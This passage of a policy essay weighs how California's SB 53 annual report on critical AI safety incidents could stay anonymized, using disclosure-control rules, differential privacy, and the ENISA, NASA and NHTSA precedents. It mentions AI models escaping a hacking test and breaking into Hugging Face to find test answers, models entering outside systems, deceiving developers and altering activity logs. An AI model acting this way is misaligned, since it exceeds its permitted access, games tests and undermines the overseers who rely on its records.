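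In this example the company had already announced the incident, so the reader learns only that the company reported it as a critical safety incident and that Cal OES included it in the report. A plaintiff might find that useful. The developer that made no announcement remains under some suspicion for an incident at another company, and a report that named companies would clear that developer.

Public announcements can also make identification harder. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered outside systems, so an entry reading "one intrusion during internal testing" would fit any of the four. But a single extra detail could point to one company. If the entry mentioned that the model was looking for answers to a test, most readers would think of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

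### What the standard rules would remove

Statistical offices would probably not publish such an entry. A hypothetical, much worse year can show how much their rules would allow them to publish. In that year, five of the six developers, labeled A to E, have 12 incidents between them. The letters show who filed and would not be published.

| Kind of incident | Internal use | Other use |
|---|---|---|
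| Deception of the developer | 6 (A 4, B 1, C 1) | 3 (B 2, D 1) |
| Loss of control | 1 (A) | 1 (C) |
| Unauthorised access to weights | 0 | 1 (E) |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 |

British law sets a minimum of five contributors for business statistics. If the same minimum applied here, none of the five cells that contain incidents could be published. The subtotals could not be published either, because the nine deception cases come from four developers and the seven internal-use cases from three. That would leave only the grand total of 12.

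A dominance rule that blocks any cell in which one company supplies more than 75% of the incidents is more lenient. It removes the three cells with a single incident but allows the cells with 6 and 3 incidents, where the largest contributor supplies two-thirds. The p% rule, which is based on what a rival could work out, also removes the cell with 3, because Developer D could subtract its own incident and learn that the others had exactly two. That leaves one cell out of five, before any further blanking to stop readers from working out the missing values by subtraction.

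There would probably be fewer than twelve incidents. If there were only two, they would come from at most two developers, and even the total would fall below the minimum count. Cal OES could publish a total only in a year when at least five of the six companies had a critical safety incident. If it published zeros but withheld small numbers, readers could infer from a blank that something had happened, but not what. A report with no figures would also be hard to reconcile with a law that requires aggregated information.

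Random noise avoids blanks but creates a different problem. Differential privacy is a way of adding noise so that the published figure would be almost as likely whether or not any one record was included. A common choice is to draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x|/b}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$, where $b$ is its scale. With a scale of 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and adding or removing one incident changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7.

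If the true count is two and Cal OES rounds the noisy result to a whole number, these are the chances of each figure appearing.

| Published figure | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | 11% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 or more | 11% |

The published figure would be wrong about 61% of the time. A year with no incidents would have a 30% chance of appearing to have at least one, and legislators would probably care most about the distinction between none and some. Even if the true count doubled from two to four, the noisy figure before rounding would have about a one in seven chance of falling.

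The same noise would barely affect ENISA's total of 188 incidents, since a standard deviation of 1.4 is less than 1% of that total. A scale of 1 protects only a single incident. To hide whether developer A, which had five incidents, appeared in the data at all, Cal OES would need a scale of 5. The standard deviation would then be about 7, more than half the total even in the year with 12 incidents.

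### Matching Europe's largest outages to the news

ENISA's statistics cover far more companies, which makes each one harder to identify. Even so, readers can plausibly identify one of the largest incidents, the failure of an over-the-top service that three countries reported in 2021. That failure accounted for most of the 4,442 million user hours lost to human error at such services.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went down. News outlets reported the outage the same day, including Ireland's The Journal in *WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook down with users complaining of outages* (2021). Martinho and Strickx described it from the outside for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. Facebook's web address stopped working at about 15:50 UTC and returned at 21:20. They traced the cause to a configuration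 change that affected Facebook's whole internal network.

As a rough check, dividing 4,442 million user hours by the outage's 5.5 hours gives about 808 million users, far more than the EU's 450 million inhabitants. Split among three reports, that is about 270 million users each, which is believable for a messaging service used all over Europe. This also supports the suspicion that each of the three countries counted users across the EU. If they did, counting the outage once would reduce the year's total from 5,106 million user hours to roughly 2,100 million.

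This evidence is strong but circumstantial. The three reports differed, so equal shares are only an approximation, and the 4,442 million may include smaller incidents. The stated causes also do not match perfectly. Malatras and colleagues mention a "faulty hardware update", while Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) attributes the outage to the system that manages its global backbone network capacity. Still, few other services could have lost so many European users at once.

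National regulators can also weaken ENISA's anonymity by publishing their own figures. The *Network Operations Annual Report 2021* (2022) from ComReg, Ireland's telecoms regulator, attributes 9,822,864 lost user hours to Storm Barra in December. ENISA's figure for all natural phenomena in Europe that year was 41 million. If Ireland reported the whole loss to ENISA, that one storm in one country made up about 24% of the European figure, and a reader can subtract it to find the remainder.

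ComReg also says that 24 incidents were reported to it in 2021. If it passed on all of them, Ireland supplied 14% of ENISA's 168 incidents with about 1% of the EU's population. ENISA's anonymity normally hides this kind of imbalance, which suggests that the European count depends heavily on which regulators report the most. ComReg published all this without naming an operator.

Something similar may happen with the 2025 figures. Lisboeta's *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026) says that Portugal's regulator counted the blackout of 28 April, and that incidents affected 14.6 million subscribers, largely because of the blackout. If ENISA's charts show a jump in losses from power cuts that year, most readers will be able to guess where the losses occurred.

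Other large figures are much harder to match to a particular incident. Lule attributes 10,025 million lost user hours in 2022 to over-the-top services, but about 40 incidents involved these services and none stands out in the text. Eight floods caused a loss of 318 million user hours in 2024, but severe floods hit central Europe that September and the Valencia region of Spain that October, so the total does not point to one country. Europe has enough incidents to make an ordinary outage hard to identify, though a famous one can still be recognized. California may have only a few incidents, any of which could be well known.

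### Other ways to write the report

Cal OES could pool several years before publishing details. At two incidents a year, a three-year table would cover six incidents, perhaps from three or four developers. This is still below the usual minimum, but it would at least make it harder to match an incident to the news of a particular month. The periods should not overlap, because totals of 6 for 2026–2028 and 9 for 2027–2029 would show readers that 2029 had three more incidents than 2026. With separate three-year blocks, however, legislators would wait until 2029 for the first table, and a change of definition in 2027 would fall in the middle of the period it covers. SB 53 also requires a report every year, so Cal OES could pool the detailed tables but not the annual total.

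Broader categories offer only limited help with anonymity. In the example with 12 incidents, combining deception with loss of control gives 11 incidents, but they still come from only four developers. The merged category would also hide whether an incident involved deception or only loss of control, and the two need different remedies.

A report could instead describe causes and lessons without counting anything. ComReg does some of this. It warns operators that six major incidents in 2021 involved firewalls and tells them to test, scale and update such equipment thoroughly. It also says that procedural mistakes during network changes often made outages longer. An engineer can act on that advice without knowing which operator had the problem. Cal OES could similarly advise developers to keep activity logs where AI agents cannot alter them, without saying whose agents had altered theirs. But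 legislators could not tell whether the advice came from one incident or ten, or whether matters were improving. They would also have to trust Cal OES's choice of lessons.

The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 takes this approach for a much larger group. It requires CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to publish "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations" every quarter. Companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In 2024, CISA estimated that its proposed rules would cover about 316,000 organisations, so an anonymous observation about a hospital could refer to any of thousands.

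The federal duty to report begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. California passed SB 53 before there were any compulsory filings, or public reports drawn from them, to learn from. Unlike SB 53, the federal law also limits the use of a filing to regulate or punish the company that sent it. That protection may encourage candour more than anonymity does.

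Cal OES could also name developers that agree to it. Companies that have already published an account of an incident would lose little by agreeing, and Cal OES could link to that account from a separate web page if it thought that the word "anonymized" kept names out of the annual report. But companies would choose which incidents the public saw. Refusals would also help readers guess who was involved. If Cal OES reported four incidents and three developers agreed to be named for one each, readers would look for the developer behind the fourth mainly among companies that had said nothing. A related problem, which Arnold and Llerena point out, is that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that do not.

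NHTSA's design is the most informative. It publishes one record per incident, which names the company but has some passages redacted. California's version could name the developer and give the month, the kind of incident, whether it involved internal use, and a plain description. The Legislature would have to change SB 53's wording before the annual report could include such records. To prevent blanket redactions like Tesla's, the Legislature could also require developers to justify each redaction separately, and have each one expire on a set date, such as a year after the filing, unless the developer renews the claim.

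Under the present law, Cal OES could publish the yearly total, the number of different developers involved and a set of lessons, and leave the cross-tabulation of categories for a later report covering several years. The number of developers would be useful because four incidents at one company suggest a different problem from four incidents spread across four companies. Publishing it would make the companies slightly easier to identify, as would publishing almost any other useful fact.

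### NASA's anonymous reports and aviation's public ones

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is perhaps the best evidence that anonymous accounts can be detailed and useful. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have used it to report hazards and mistakes, including their own.

NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the reporter for more detail. They then remove the reporter's identity and send back the part of the form that contained it. The public database keeps the narrative, often in the reporter's own words, but gives only the month and a six-hour block of the day, and can replace an airport's code with "ZZZ". The Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine reporters or suspend their licences for unintentionally breaking a rule if they report it within ten days and meet certain other conditions.

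The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so a narrative about a crew that misread an altitude one morning in March could have come from thousands of people. The same editing would not protect an AI developer. If Cal OES removed the names, the date and the model from an account of the Hugging Face attack, readers could still identify OpenAI because the account would describe agents that escaped from a hacking test and broke into another company's systems to find the answers. To prevent that, Cal OES would have to remove the events themselves, which would also remove the lessons.

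NASA's reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. They provide explanations and warnings, much like the reports that CISA must publish. SB 53 requires developers to report, so California could in principle provide a reliable count, but that count would be hard to break down because there are so few developers.

Aviation also does not keep its most serious events anonymous. NASA does not protect reports about accidents or crimes in the same way, and passes them to the responsible authorities. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates major accidents and publishes reports that name the airline and the aircraft. Most of the incidents that must be reported under SB 53 involve actual harm, so they are more like accidents than like the near misses that most of NASA's reporters describe.

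### Whether developers need anonymity

The main argument for anonymity is that companies would report more candidly. It may also be fairer, because the companies that search hardest for problems could look worst in a published list. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem. They also want clear rules to keep intellectual property confidential.

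Security is mostly a reason to delay naming a developer. An annual report will usually come out months after the incident, and Cal OES could hold back the name until the developer has repaired the flaw.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is weaker for large AI developers, which risk a fine if they don't report an incident, than for pilots, who risk their careers by admitting a mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publicly disclosed incidents in 2026 that they may not have had to report. However, they chose how to describe those incidents, and being named on a state list of critical safety incidents might worry them more than publishing a blog post.

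Outsiders can do more with a named incident. Arnold and Llerena observe that academics, independent critics and employees of both OpenAI and its competitors examined the Hugging Face breach in public, and argue that this scrutiny would improve the investigation. They pass on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, such as how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions the models had received and how much effort it took to stop them. An anonymous report could answer those questions, but even if it also covered whether the company had failed to act on similar incidents before and how soon it warned the victim, readers could not use it to hold that company to account.

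Compulsory naming would expose companies that don't volunteer information to the same scrutiny as those that do. It would also be more honest with developers than a promise of anonymity that the state may not be able to keep. If a company files a frank account because it was promised anonymity, and a journalist identifies it within a day by comparing the annual report with old blog posts, the next filing will probably be less frank.

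When an incident has caused serious harm, the stronger case is for naming the developer after a delay and allowing it to withhold specific technical details. Near misses are a harder choice because companies have more freedom to overlook them. Cal OES could publish lessons from them without names or dates, as long as it warned developers that readers might still guess which company was involved.
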